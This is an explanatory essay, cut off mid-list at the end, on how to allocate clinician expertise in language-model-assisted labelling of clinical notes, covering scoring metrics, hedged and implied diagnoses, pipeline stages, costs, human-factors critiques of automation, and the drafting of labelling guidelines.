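# Where expert judgement belongs in model-assisted labelling of clinical text

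## Clinical text labelling and the points where an expert can enter

Clinical text labelling turns the free text in a patient's record (admission notes, discharge summaries, pathology reports) into values that a computer can count. A label may be a diagnosis, a finding, a measurement or a billing code. Researchers use labels to find patients for a study, and developers use them to train and test models. Hospitals and governments need them for payment and statistics. *A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2022) lists reimbursement, public health surveillance and research among the uses of diagnosis codes, and notes that a code often triggers an automated care pathway.

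Language models can now do much of the reading involved in labelling clinical text in seconds. Clinicians have little time to help, so anyone who sets up a labelling project has to decide which steps need an expert and what to ask the expert at each step.

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of its 10,000 discharge summaries describe bleeding in a patient who was taking an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. Draper, Anderson and colleagues (2026) describe a similar, real project at the Mayo Clinic in *Comparison of Rule-Based Natural Language Processing and Diagnosis Code Approaches*. They looked for major bleeds among 111,338 patients on anticoagulants and found bleeding terms in 773,779 notes and radiology reports.

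The hospital would have to read some notes before relying on its billing codes to count bleeds, because the share they identify depends on the kind of bleed. Gaspar, Zayene and colleagues (2025) tested billing codes on discharge summaries from Lausanne in *Natural Language Processing and ICD-10 Coding for Detecting Bleeding Events*, and the codes identified 3 per cent of the severe bleeds that clinicians had marked. In the Mayo test data, by contrast, the primary diagnosis code identified 95 per cent of bleeds in the brain and spine, but only 21 per cent of those at other critical sites, such as the eye or a joint.

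### Four tasks on one fragment

Take an invented line from one of the 10,000 summaries: "78F on warfarin for AF, admitted with melaena, Hb 71, 2 units red cells given." Warfarin is an anticoagulant, AF is atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), melaena is black stool from digested blood, and Hb is haemoglobin. An annotator could do four different things with it:

- classify the whole note: bleeding on an anticoagulant, yes;
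- mark a span, here the word "melaena";
- extract a value: haemoglobin, 71 g/L;
- assign a code: K92.1, which stands for melaena in the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10).

Code assignment means choosing among more than 68,000 codes in ICD-10 coding systems, by Ji and colleagues' count. A model that does one task well may still do another badly. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) cite earlier work in which models understood a clinical concept but failed to retrieve its code. They therefore tested only whole-note classification in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*.

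### Scoring the labels

A team scores a model by comparing the model's answers with reference labels, which the team treats as correct. Suppose clinicians have labelled 100 of the summaries and a model has labelled the same 100.

| | Reference: bleed | Reference: no bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: bleed | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Model: no bleed | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right, here 16 of 24, or 0.67. Recall, which clinicians know as sensitivity, is the share of true bleeds that the model finds, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.73.

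None of the three counts the 72 correct negatives, which is an advantage when events are rare. The random sample on which Draper and colleagues validated their method contained 34 bleeds in 30,757 patient-months. A program that always answered "no bleed" would be right for 99.9 per cent of those patient-months but would miss every bleed.

Precision usually falls as recall rises. When Draper and colleagues required both the text method and the billing codes to indicate a bleed, precision was 0.86 and recall 0.56. When they accepted either one, recall rose to 0.82 and precision fell to 0.37. A hospital that plans to check every flagged chart may well prefer the second setting.

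Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. If the table compared two people rather than a model and a reference, they would agree on 88 of 100 notes, with one labelling 24 per cent of the notes "bleed" and the other 20 per cent. Independent guessing at those rates would give agreement of 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.656. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.88 − 0.656) ÷ (1 − 0.656), or 0.65. A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means it is perfect.

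Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score considerably. In *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language*, a study of obstetric notes, annotators agreed 72 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.4. Hier and colleagues warn that kappa is also unreliable for rare labels. The Mayo reviewers' kappa was 0.66, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.38 to 0.88.

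### Why notes are hard to label

The note "CT head: no intracranial haemorrhage" mentions a bleed but reports that there wasn't one. Software handles plain negation like this fairly well. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a classifier scored against physicians' labels reached an F1 of 0.97 on negated mentions. It had more trouble with hedging. In 11 of its 20 errors, it marked a condition near words such as "likely" or "concerning for" as merely possible when physicians judged it to be present.

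It isn't obvious that the physicians were right and the software wrong. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, built a five-level scale of uncertainty with help from a clinician and a linguist, and they put "likely" under "probable", a level of its own. Whether "likely GI bleed" counts as a bleed is a decision about the label, and a better model will not settle it. Models also tend to drop the hedge altogether. When Du and colleagues had three models summarise or simplify notes without special instructions, roughly two in five uncertain or negated statements came out as definite. (Reviewers judged 82 per cent of a sample of the underlying annotations correct, so the figure is approximate.)

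Abbreviations are a problem for people too. *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning* gives the example of "MR", which can stand for mister, mitral regurgitation or modified release. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* describes a 2015 Sydney study in which up to 47 per cent of general practitioners misread common abbreviations from hospital letters.

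Notes also imply facts that nobody wrote down. "Hb 112 to 71 overnight, apixaban held, transfused 2 units" strongly suggests a bleed without naming it. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of emergency-department diagnoses, 57 per cent of the diagnoses supported by the record were not named in the text. Yang, Lyng and colleagues (2026) collected similar cases in *MedicalBench*, such as a low haemoglobin that implies anaemia, and the best models they tested reached an F1 of 0.62. They chose positive cases that two earlier models had missed, so models should do better on ordinary notes.

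By contrast, *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) reports F1 scores of 96 to 99.9 per cent for extracting stated items, such as allergies and medications, from discharge summaries. Yang and colleagues also found that GPT-5 scored 0.56 when the prompt included an instruction to consider implied evidence and 0.33 without it.

### The pipeline, step by step

The team starts with a label scheme, which lists the labels and the type of value each can take. For the bleeding project, that could be yes or no, or the four labels Gaspar and colleagues used: severe bleeding, clinically significant bleeding, history of bleeding and no bleeding. An expert can say which distinctions matter and fill gaps in official definitions. For example, the international definition of major bleeding includes a fall in haemoglobin of at least 2 g/dL but gives no time limit, so Draper and colleagues had to choose one. They counted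 a fall from any result in the past 30 days or from the immediately preceding result, however old.

The guidelines come next. These are the written rules for applying the labels, which people follow and models receive in their prompts. *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (Guellil, Andres and colleagues, 2025) has a rule for "She slipped but did not fall" (label it as a fall, then add a negation mark) and another for laxatives that a patient takes only to prevent constipation. In the bleeding project, a clinician might have to decide whether to count nosebleeds, or blood loss during surgery, which the Mayo team excluded.

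Next, someone chooses which records people will label. A random sample may contain very few bleeds, so Gaspar and colleagues used text clustering to pick 400 promising summaries out of 7,513. At this stage, a clinician could describe cases such a search would miss, such as a patient who received a transfusion but whose notes never mention blood loss.

The model labels the full set. This step needs the expert least, perhaps only for a few worked examples in the prompt. But it needs careful engineering, because a model can give different answers to the same note on repeated runs, as *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* points out.

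At review, people check some or all of the model's answers. The team can ask an expert to correct the model's answer or to label the note without seeing that answer, and can decide how many people review each case. When the Mayo reviewers built their reference labels, one person could settle an obvious non-event, while at least two people reviewed any ambiguous mention that the first reader could not rule out.

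Adjudication settles the disagreements that remain. Gaspar and colleagues had a fourth clinician decide when the first three differed. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, two oncologists read each patient's record without seeing each other's answers or the system's. They could abstain when the record did not support an answer, and a senior haematologist reviewed their disagreements. A model can do some of this work. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), which concerns trial protocols rather than patient notes, a model adjudicates first, and experts receive its low-confidence decisions along with a random sample of the rest.

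An audit covers the labels that no expert has seen. For the bleeding project, a clinician might label a few hundred randomly chosen summaries from the accepted pile to estimate the error rate in the rest. Finally, an expert can judge whether the labels are good enough for a particular use. Hier and colleagues think model labels suit research on large groups of patients, but would want prospective validation and human oversight before anyone used them to guide an individual's care.

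### Touchpoints and the "human in the loop"

An expert touchpoint is a planned step at which a domain expert gives a judgement that changes the labels or the rules for making them. In *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models*, Vijayaraghavan, Kawatra and colleagues (2026) use the word "touchpoint" for the clinician's part in their project. Their design took into account the claim that people handle context and ambiguity well but long, repetitive work badly.

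The more familiar phrase, "human in the loop", is much looser. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, observe that computer scientists apply it both to an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose a stricter definition, in which a person is in the loop if the process can produce no output without them. This still includes any compulsory sign-off, so a clinician who clicks "approve" 10,000 times without reading is in the loop despite contributing no judgement. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) calls this rubber-stamping and does not count it as oversight.

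Experts can also contribute well outside the labelling loop. Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, had a model decide whether patients had recently lived in a nursing home or similar facility. They read the 23 notes from one hospital system on which the model and the human reviewers disagreed, and found that the model often counted independent retirement housing as such a facility. They rewrote the prompt and applied it to all 1,067 notes from a second system, where accuracy rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

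### Who labels, and what it costs

Clinicians know what the writer of a note probably meant and which differences would change treatment. Professional coders know the classification and the billing rules, but a correct billing code may still be a poor answer to a research question. Data scientists know how models fail and can take over routine labelling once a clinician has explained the rules. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, are numerous and bring ordinary reading ability, but privacy rules usually prevent them from seeing hospital notes. They may also be the easiest to replace. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) cites studies in which ChatGPT matched or beat crowdworkers on several text-labelling tasks.

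Seniority matters less than one might expect on some questions. Hier and colleagues had a pre-medical student and a senior neurologist label 100 notes for 17 neurological features. The two agreed on 90 per cent of the 1,700 decisions. The same neurologist adjudicated the 165 disagreements and decided 72 in the student's favour.

Goodman and colleagues compared human review with GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, for answering a simple question about each note. Human review took a mean of 2.5 minutes and cost $0.63 to $0.83 per note, based on research assistants' wages and excluding training time. The model took 4 to 6 seconds and cost $0.03. At the second hospital system, where a single assistant read each note, a recheck found that 35 of the model's 41 apparent false positives were human errors. Counting those 35 as correct would raise the model's precision from 52 to about 93 per cent. The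 investigators did not adjust their figures, because they had rechecked only the disagreements and would have missed any error that the model and the assistant shared.

Specialist judgement on a hard question costs far more than the research assistants' reading. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), 13 oncologists used 121 patients' notes to trace each patient's path through a treatment guideline. They averaged 46.5 minutes a note at $500 an hour, or nearly $390 a note. At these rates, reading all 10,000 discharge summaries would take research assistants about 417 hours and cost $6,300 to $8,300, while oncologists would take 7,750 hours at a cost of about $3.9 million.

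## What people and models each do well

An oncologist who costs nearly $390 a note should be reading only what nobody cheaper, and no model, can handle. Ines Montani, co-founder and chief executive of the software company Explosion, has proposed a way to find that work which starts from what people are good and bad at. She makes the argument in a post on the company's blog about "human-in-the-loop distillation", a method she also presented in talks in 2024. A large language model labels some text, a person corrects the labels, and developers train a much smaller model on the result. The argument about the person's part goes roughly like this:

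1. People are very good at context and ambiguity.
2. They are much worse than machines at remembering things and at repeating a series of steps consistently.
3. Too much information overwhelms them, and they then make mistakes through inattention.
4. A project should therefore ask people only for judgements that depend on context.

Montani uses the conclusion mainly to advise on what to put on an annotator's screen. The conclusion also implies a division of labour, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues used it that way.

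Explosion sells Prodigy, an annotation tool that supports this method. According to slides by Montani, more than 900 companies use it. Explosion gains if customers believe that human corrections are worth making. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the post presents its premises as common knowledge and cites no studies for them.

### Fitts's list and its critics

Engineers were dividing work along these lines long before language models. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, of Ohio State University, edited a report on the future of air traffic control that compared people with the machines of the time. It rated people higher at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. It rated machines higher at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating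 routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing several things at once.

Montani's version is close to this list except on memory. Fitts and his co-authors judged that people had better long-term memory, because no machine in 1951 could search a large store for the facts relevant to a new problem. A language model does this routinely. Fitts and his co-authors had allowed for such changes, writing that they could not foresee what machines engineers would build. Fitts later called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

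Even an up-to-date list would leave out how a person's job changes when a machine takes over part of it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this change in industrial plants, where a designer who automates as much as possible leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. One of these is usually monitoring the machine, which people do badly. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's experiments as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

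The operator also loses the knowledge that comes from doing the work. In the plants Bainbridge describes, operators who ran a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has no time to do this. Similarly, a clinician who sees only the 50 hardest notes in a project may have little sense of how doctors at that hospital normally describe a bleed.

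Fitts's report had given much the same warning about monitoring. It described people as poor monitors and proposed that machines should monitor people instead. The list's best-known critic therefore agrees with the report on this point, although people who use the list to allocate tasks can easily miss the warning.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected the whole approach (MABA-MABA is short for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer cannot give one part of a job to a machine and expect the rest to stay the same. They preferred to ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

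A professional coder who is given a model's draft codes stops coding and starts checking, which is a different job and may not be quicker. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers were no faster with a model's suggested labels than without them, though they reported more confidence. Bainbridge describes an earlier case in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

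Montani's own method runs into this difficulty. At a workshop she co-hosted, participants corrected a model's labels for dishes, ingredients and equipment in online posts about cooking. After about eight hours of work and 800 training examples, the small model matched the large one, with an F1 of 0.74. Some corrections required a person to understand the context, but much of the work was probably the kind of repetition that people are supposed to do badly. Anyone who takes the argument seriously has to ask whether a person should be correcting 800 examples one after another.

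### Memory and repetition

Working memory holds only a few separate items, for the few seconds in which a person uses them. Labelling can easily require more, because an annotator may have to remember a list of labels, the exceptions in the guidelines and something from page one of a note while reading page six. According to Fitts's report, people doing demanding mental work can also attend to only one problem at a time, unless they have practised the tasks heavily. A model receives the guidelines and the note together, and a long list of labels is much less of a burden for it.

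The vigilance experiments studied people watching for rare signals, so they apply less directly to an annotator who reads each note and gives an answer. A reviewer who approves a model's answers is closer to the situation Mackworth studied, and gets closer as the model improves and its errors become rarer. If a model is right on 97 notes in 100, the reviewer meets an error about once in 33 notes. At 2.5 minutes a note, the pace of the research assistants in Goodman and colleagues' study, that is about one error every 83 minutes.

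*Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* (Turner, Appaji and colleagues, 2025) directly compares people and a model on routine extraction. The task was to record 12 scanner settings, such as magnetic field strength, from 44 brain-imaging papers. Graduate students extracted nine of the settings and reviewed each other's work, and senior researchers checked the human labels in several further passes. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, extracted all 12 settings.

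| | Values checked | Errors or mismatches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 396 | 23 | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o, first score | 792 | 35 | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o, after review | 792 | 18 | 97.7% |
| Full human process | 528 | 2 | 99.6% |

The denominators differ because some settings consist of up to three numbers, such as the dimensions of a voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). The team counted each number separately for the model but counted the whole setting as one value for people. Sixteen of the model's 35 mismatches arose because it correctly expanded "1 mm³ isotropic" into three equal dimensions. In another, it gave a scanner's field strength as 2.89 tesla where the human label was 3, and the paper contained both figures. Even if each of the 18 remaining mismatches affected a different setting, the model would have 510 of 528 settings right, or 96.6 per cent. So it probably got a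 few more values right than the students did.

The full human process was better than either, which shows that people can do repetitive work very accurately if they do it several times. But it took at least 60 hours, or more than 80 minutes a paper. The model's run took about 15 minutes and cost 90 cents, after about three hours of development. The researchers found the last two human errors only when they checked where the model's labels differed from the human ones.

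A single reviewer can make the model's labels less accurate. Suppose a student with 94.2 per cent accuracy labels every value without seeing the model's answer, and overrules the model whenever the two differ. The final labels are then the student's, so their accuracy is 94.2 per cent, lower than the model's. The reviewer improves the result only if they are right in more than half of the cases where they change the model's answer. Looking more closely at those cases would help, as would keeping the model's answer when the reviewer is unsure.

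People doing routine labelling seem especially prone to missing labels that apply. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, studied labels for short sentences in the language-learning app Duolingo, which needs to match each sentence to a suitable character. Annotators had marked whether the speaker must be, say, an adult, a parent or a vegetarian, often in batches of more than 10,000 sentences. The researchers later wrote fuller guidelines and had part of the collection relabelled. Measured against the new labels, the original annotators were nearly always right when they applied a label, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes. But they frequently failed to apply labels that belonged, and recall was often around 0.5, exceeding 0.8 only for "male" and "female".

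The true rate of omission must be lower than this suggests, for two reasons. First, the guidelines had changed in the meantime. "Adult" originally covered things like alcohol and having a spouse, and the new rules added professional, financial and civic responsibilities, so a sentence about a mortgage could count as an omission even though the annotator had followed the rules at the time. Second, the sample contained about two cases where a model disagreed with the original label for every case where they agreed. If annotators found 90 of 100 vegetarian speakers and a model found all 100, a sample containing the 10 omissions and only five of the successes would put the annotators' recall at 0.33, when the real figure is 0.90.

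Clinical readers miss things too. In Goodman and colleagues' recheck, most of the model's apparent false alarms were cases that a research assistant had missed. Experts can also be inconsistent. In Hier and colleagues' study, the senior neurologist ruled in the student's favour in about 4 per cent of all decisions, each time reversing their own earlier answer. Some of those reversals may have been changes of mind about borderline cases, but others were probably slips.

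Models can be inconsistent. Earlier work reviewed in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that a model's labels can change with the wording of the prompt and the order in which it lists the choices. Turner and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of three types of scan each of 25 papers used, and it scored 84 per cent. For the nine papers with errors, they started again, asked the model to summarise the paper, and then repeated the original prompt word for word. The score rose to 97.3 per cent, matching the students' score. The summaries didn't mention the type of scan the model had missed, and the researchers could not explain the improvement.

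A faulty prompt can affect a whole collection at once. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, a quirk in the prompt's format led Claude 3.7 Sonnet to discuss the example sentence instead of the target sentence in 76 per cent of its explanations. Running the same model again with the same prompt may well reproduce the fault. A tired annotator's omissions are more scattered, and a second reader will catch many of them.

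Human inconsistency can also be useful. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers treat variation in human performance as a liability when it is an "indispensable asset". An annotator who departs from a guideline may have lost concentration or found a case that the guideline handles badly. A project that corrects every departure without checking the reason loses information about where the guideline fails.

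### Too much information, or too little

People can have trouble with too little information as well as too much. Bainbridge thought that a proliferation of flashing red alarms would confuse operators more than help them, and a reviewer faced with a 12-page record and 30 suggested labels could have the same trouble. The vigilance experiments found that attention also fails when too little happens. Fitts's report addressed both problems by proposing that people work best when information arrives at a rate between an upper and a lower limit, although it could offer only rough estimates of those limits.

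Reviewers on a labelling project need something to decide. Cutting the information on the screen won't alone keep them alert if every answer is "yes, correct". That is a reason to send them a mixture of cases in which their answer is often in doubt, and to use some other check for long runs of easy approvals.

### Context and disagreement

Montani's first premise, that people are good at context and ambiguity, is harder to test, because researchers usually score models against labels that people gave. *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared four models' labels with experts' labels in finance, law and biomedicine. One task was to decide how a treatment plan in a daily progress note related to the doctor's assessment of the patient. The best model on that task, Claude 3 Opus, agreed with the experts on 71 per cent of cases. Across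 all the tasks, the models averaged between 57 and 68 per cent, which the researchers describe as 32 to 43 per cent behind human experts. Those gaps are the models' scores subtracted from 100, which assumes that the experts are always right, so a model loses marks for differing from the expert label even where a second expert would have differed from it too.

Newer models still have trouble with hedged and implied meaning in clinical text, as Du and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found. Gao and colleagues' annotators complained of a related fault outside medicine, where models labelled a speaker a parent because the word "mom" appeared, although the sentence was about somebody else. A person reading with ordinary attention would rarely make that mistake.

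People do not always do better than models when the text is unclear. Three of the papers in Turner and colleagues' study described the scan in muddled terms, and an expert worked out what the writers had probably meant. The students agreed with the expert on one paper and GPT-4o agreed on another. On the third, the students ignored the information and the model recorded half of it. In a more difficult task, choosing among 41 psychiatric labels for each group of participants, GPT-4o scored 90.8 per cent and the researchers estimated the students' accuracy at 83.3 per cent. The two figures come from different papers, and the model also had to count the participants, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that people had a large advantage on the most ambiguous work.

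Clinicians also disagree with each other about context. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026) contains 134 cases in which a patient's question could be answered from a hospital note. Each sentence of the note was labelled essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. Clinicians who reviewed the first set of labels kept 2,653 of 3,450, or 77 per cent. Demner-Fushman, who is a doctor, then reviewed the clinicians' version and kept 83 per cent. The reviewers could see the existing labels, which may have made them more likely to agree, so clinicians working separately might have differed more often.

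More than half of the changes in the second review were from "essential" to "supplementary". The clinicians probably understood most of these sentences but used a different threshold between the two labels, so the disagreement is weak evidence about anyone's ability to read a note.

### Three problems called ambiguity

"Ambiguity" covers at least three problems in labelling. The wording of a note may be unclear, the note may omit a fact the reader needs, or nobody may have decided what the label means. Each needs a different remedy, as these invented examples from the bleeding project show.

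| What is unclear | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "MR" beside the result of a heart scan | The rest of the note |
| A fact outside the note | "On study drug", which could be an anticoagulant or a placebo | The trial's records, or someone who runs the trial |
| The meaning of the label | A nosebleed that stopped without treatment | A decision about what the hospital wants to count |

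When people say that humans are good at context, most mean that humans can work out unclear wording. For example, a careful reader who knows some medicine can see that "MR" beside a heart scan means mitral regurgitation. Linguists deal with the same problem. Míguez-Rego (2026), in *Large language models as first-pass filters for corpus annotation*, used models to help decide whether the Galician noun "pobo" meant "people" or "village" in a given passage. In both cases the answer is in the text, so a better reader, human or model, will find it more often.

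Careful reading cannot supply a fact that the note leaves out. In Montani's example, a model cannot work out from a phone review whether the phone is still the manufacturer's latest. She advises developers to have the model identify the phone and then look up its release date in a database. Hospital notes often have similar gaps, such as the name of a care home, a ward's private abbreviation or a plan "as discussed on Thursday". The person who can fill them may be a trial coordinator who knows what the study drug is, rather than a senior haematologist from another city.

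People sometimes fill gaps in a text with information from elsewhere without saying so. Turner and colleagues recorded an error against one of their students for naming a type of scan that the study had in fact used. The student had found it in a supplement, but the label was supposed to describe only the paper itself. An expert who knows the patient could similarly label a clinical note with a true answer that nobody could derive from the text. Developers who score a model against that label will count its failure to guess the answer as an error.

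When annotators disagree because nobody has decided what a label covers, they can appear to have misread the text until someone asks them to explain their answers. Participants at Montani's workshop all knew that Cheetos were a cheese-flavoured snack, but they argued over whether Cheetos counted as an ingredient. Turner and colleagues had a more serious case with a paper that combined two new groups of participants with 21 groups from earlier studies. The human annotators listed two groups and GPT-4o listed all 23. The senior researchers wanted only the new groups, but the prompt did not include that instruction.

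A team can often find out why two annotators disagree by asking each to point to the evidence in the note. If one of them realises they missed something, the wording was clear enough and that annotator made a mistake. If both say they would need to know what the study drug was, the note lacks a necessary fact. If they agree on everything that happened to the patient but still choose different labels, the team has to decide what the label means.

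### What still needs a person as models improve

Better models should reduce the problem of unclear wording more than any other. They haven't removed it yet, and the results on hedged and implied diagnoses are good reasons to keep a clinician involved in those cases for now. A hospital can test whether this is still necessary on its own notes, and the answer may be quite different for each label. Once a model reads a certain kind of sentence as reliably as clinicians do, having them read it again mostly adds their errors to the model's.

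Whether a model lacks a fact depends more on which records it can access than on how capable it is. A hospital that connects the model to its pharmacy records and trial registers will settle many of these cases without asking anyone. Some knowledge isn't recorded in any database, such as what a particular surgeon usually means by "minor ooze". Someone has to supply it, but usually only once, because the team can then add it to the prompt.

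Even with a better model, someone would probably still have to decide what a label means. Whether a brief nosebleed counts as a bleed depends on why bleeds are being counted. A drug safety study might include it, while a study of transfusion costs would not. If the hospital hasn't decided on a purpose, the answer isn't in the notes.

A model can read the study protocol and propose a sensible labelling rule, perhaps a better one than a busy clinician would write. Gao and colleagues did something similar. They gave GPT-4o samples of labelled sentences and asked it to identify the patterns behind the annotators' choices, and language experts then turned its suggestions into guidelines. This saved the experts some work, but they still chose which suggestions to adopt. Someone who will use the results, or be accountable for them, has to make that choice or knowingly leave it to the model.

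Detailed rules can make a large difference to a model's labels. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.52 on "meat-eater" with only a brief definition and one example, and 0.86 with detailed rules, though some of the gain may have come from the step-by-step procedure in the longer prompt. But three of the models did slightly better without the rules on "serious", a label for sentences on grave or negative themes.

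Deciding what a label means also takes much less of an expert's time than applying it. If 300 of the 10,000 discharge summaries mention a brief nosebleed, one ruling covers them all. A clinician who corrects the summaries one at a time has to make that decision 300 times, and may not make it consistently.

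## Expert input on what the labels mean

One ruling on nosebleeds can determine the labels for 300 summaries because the team writes it into the guidelines, which the model receives with every note. Correcting a label changes only one entry in a table. Unless someone later uses that entry as an example in a prompt or as training data, the correction doesn't affect how the model labels the next brief nosebleed.

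A ruling helps less the more summaries the model already labels correctly. Suppose the model had labelled 200 of the 300 summaries as the clinician would want. A good ruling would fix the other 100, including those that a sample check would have missed, but a bad ruling would make the 200 correct labels wrong.

Human annotators can often manage with incomplete guidelines because someone trains them. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), a case study on disease names, treats the need for training as a sign that the written rules leave things out. When a model does the labelling, its instructions have to include what a trainer would have told the annotators.

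### What "consistent with" means

In ordinary English, "consistent with cancer" suggests that the patient may or may not have cancer, but a pathologist who writes it is often stating the diagnosis. *Iterative refinement and goal articulation to optimize large language models* (Hein, Christie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at UT Southwestern Medical Center that extracts findings from pathology reports on kidney tumours. Hein (2025) recalls in *Clinical NLP as a Socratic Seminar* that the model first read the phrase in the ordinary way. The team's pathologist explained the convention, and the team added it to the instructions that the model later applied to 3,520 reports.

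The rule needed limits. One report described a mass near the spleen as "poorly differentiated carcinoma, consistent with known renal cell carcinoma", and noted that the patient had previously had papillary kidney cancer. The team decided the model could use the earlier diagnosis in its label, provided that diagnosis still fitted the current specimen. If the pathologist had not written "consistent with", the label "papillary" would have been a serious error, because it would have reported the patient's history as a new finding.

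Another instruction backfired when the team told the model to focus on the current specimen and not on past medical history. The model began to ignore history that mattered, which Hein calls "malicious compliance". The team made the instruction more specific, but the model still had trouble using history. In a later test on 2,297 reports, the system missed 32 clear cell tumours, the most common type in the collection, and in 28 of those cases it had made incomplete use of the patient's history.

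Payal Kapur, a pathologist who co-led the study, instead says in UT Southwestern's *UTSW builds AI-driven system to improve data collection* (2025) that the biggest challenge is the range of terms clinicians use for the same finding. The system handled much of that variety well. It found all eight tumours of one rare type that has a different name in older reports, while a hand-written text search reached an F1 of only 0.11. Models seem to need less help with synonyms than with familiar phrases that have a special meaning in one profession.

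### Sorting the errors

Hein and colleagues developed their instructions on 152 reports. In each round they compared the model's labels with reference labels and traced every mismatch to one of three sources.

| Source of the mismatch | How the team recognised it | What needed fixing |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The instructions were clear and the model got the answer wrong | The prompt, for example by adding a worked example |
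| The reference label | The instructions were clear and the annotator got the answer wrong | The reference label |
| The instructions | Both answers followed the instructions but differed | The instructions, once the team had decided what it wanted |

In one mismatch caused by the instructions, a surgeon had removed a kidney and the adrenal gland beside it, but only the kidney contained cancer. One label gave the site as "kidney" and the other as "kidney; adrenal gland". Neither was a misreading, so the team had to decide whether "site" meant the organs removed or the organs that contained cancer. It chose the organs removed.

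*A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models* describes a higher-stakes case, in which a report listed a resection margin (the edge of the tissue a surgeon removes) as "negative" even though the cancer was less than 1 mm from that edge. Under many definitions, this margin would be positive because the tumour is likely to return. Until somebody chooses a definition, an annotator who copies the word and a model that applies the 1 mm rule will produce different labels.

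A team that attributes every mismatch to model error may underrate its model, and may waste effort on prompts or buy a better model when it should be deciding what the labels mean. In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, a study of German radiology reports, senior oncologists did a blinded review of the cases where a model differed from the reference. They upheld the reference label in 48 of 64 disagreements about metastasis and 50 of 64 about response to treatment. The corrections brought the model within the study's margin of human performance on treatment response, which it had originally missed. Like Goodman and colleagues, the oncologists checked only disagreements, so mistakes shared by the model and the reference remained.

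Hein and colleagues also graded mistakes as major or minor, and the grade depends on what the labels are for. A stain for the protein CA-IX can look "box-like" or "cup-like", and the difference distinguishes two types of kidney cancer. Recording the wrong pattern is a major error in a study of those cancers. It would hardly matter in a study of oncocytoma, a benign tumour that is normally negative for CA-IX, because either pattern is a positive result, which is evidence against that diagnosis.

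A data scientist and a statistician, both with years of experience in cancer research, reviewed the mismatches and passed only the unclear ones to the pathologist. After six rounds, the model made 14 major errors in 1,413 labels, or 0.99 per cent. That figure makes the system look somewhat better than it is, since the team had developed the instructions on those 152 reports and revised the reference labels along the way. The test on 2,297 other reports is better evidence. The system's average F1 in that test was 0.99 for six tumour types and 0.97 for metastasis, but it did not cover the detailed stain results, which had caused much of the difficulty.

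### Three ways of asking

Asking an expert to approve definitions drafted by a model came last among the three approaches compared in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It is the obvious way to save the expert's time, because a model can draft definitions quickly.

Their material was transcripts of online mathematics tutoring. Two education researchers, both veteran teachers, had written a codebook of 29 "tutoring moves", such as giving a hint, with "none" as a thirtieth label. They then met weekly for six months to compare their labels, settle disagreements and revise the codebook. For the experiment, He and colleagues went back to the first version. Six models from different companies used it to label 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen. Strong disagreement between the models suggested that the codebook was unclear, and the researchers used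 those cases to get three kinds of help from the experts:

- **Editing rules.** A model rewrote the codebook entries after seeing the disagreements. Each expert accepted, rejected or edited the changes to six labels.
- **Answering questions.** A model wrote six questions about each label, such as what must be present for it to apply and where a neighbouring label takes over. Each expert answered 36 questions without seeing the transcripts behind them.
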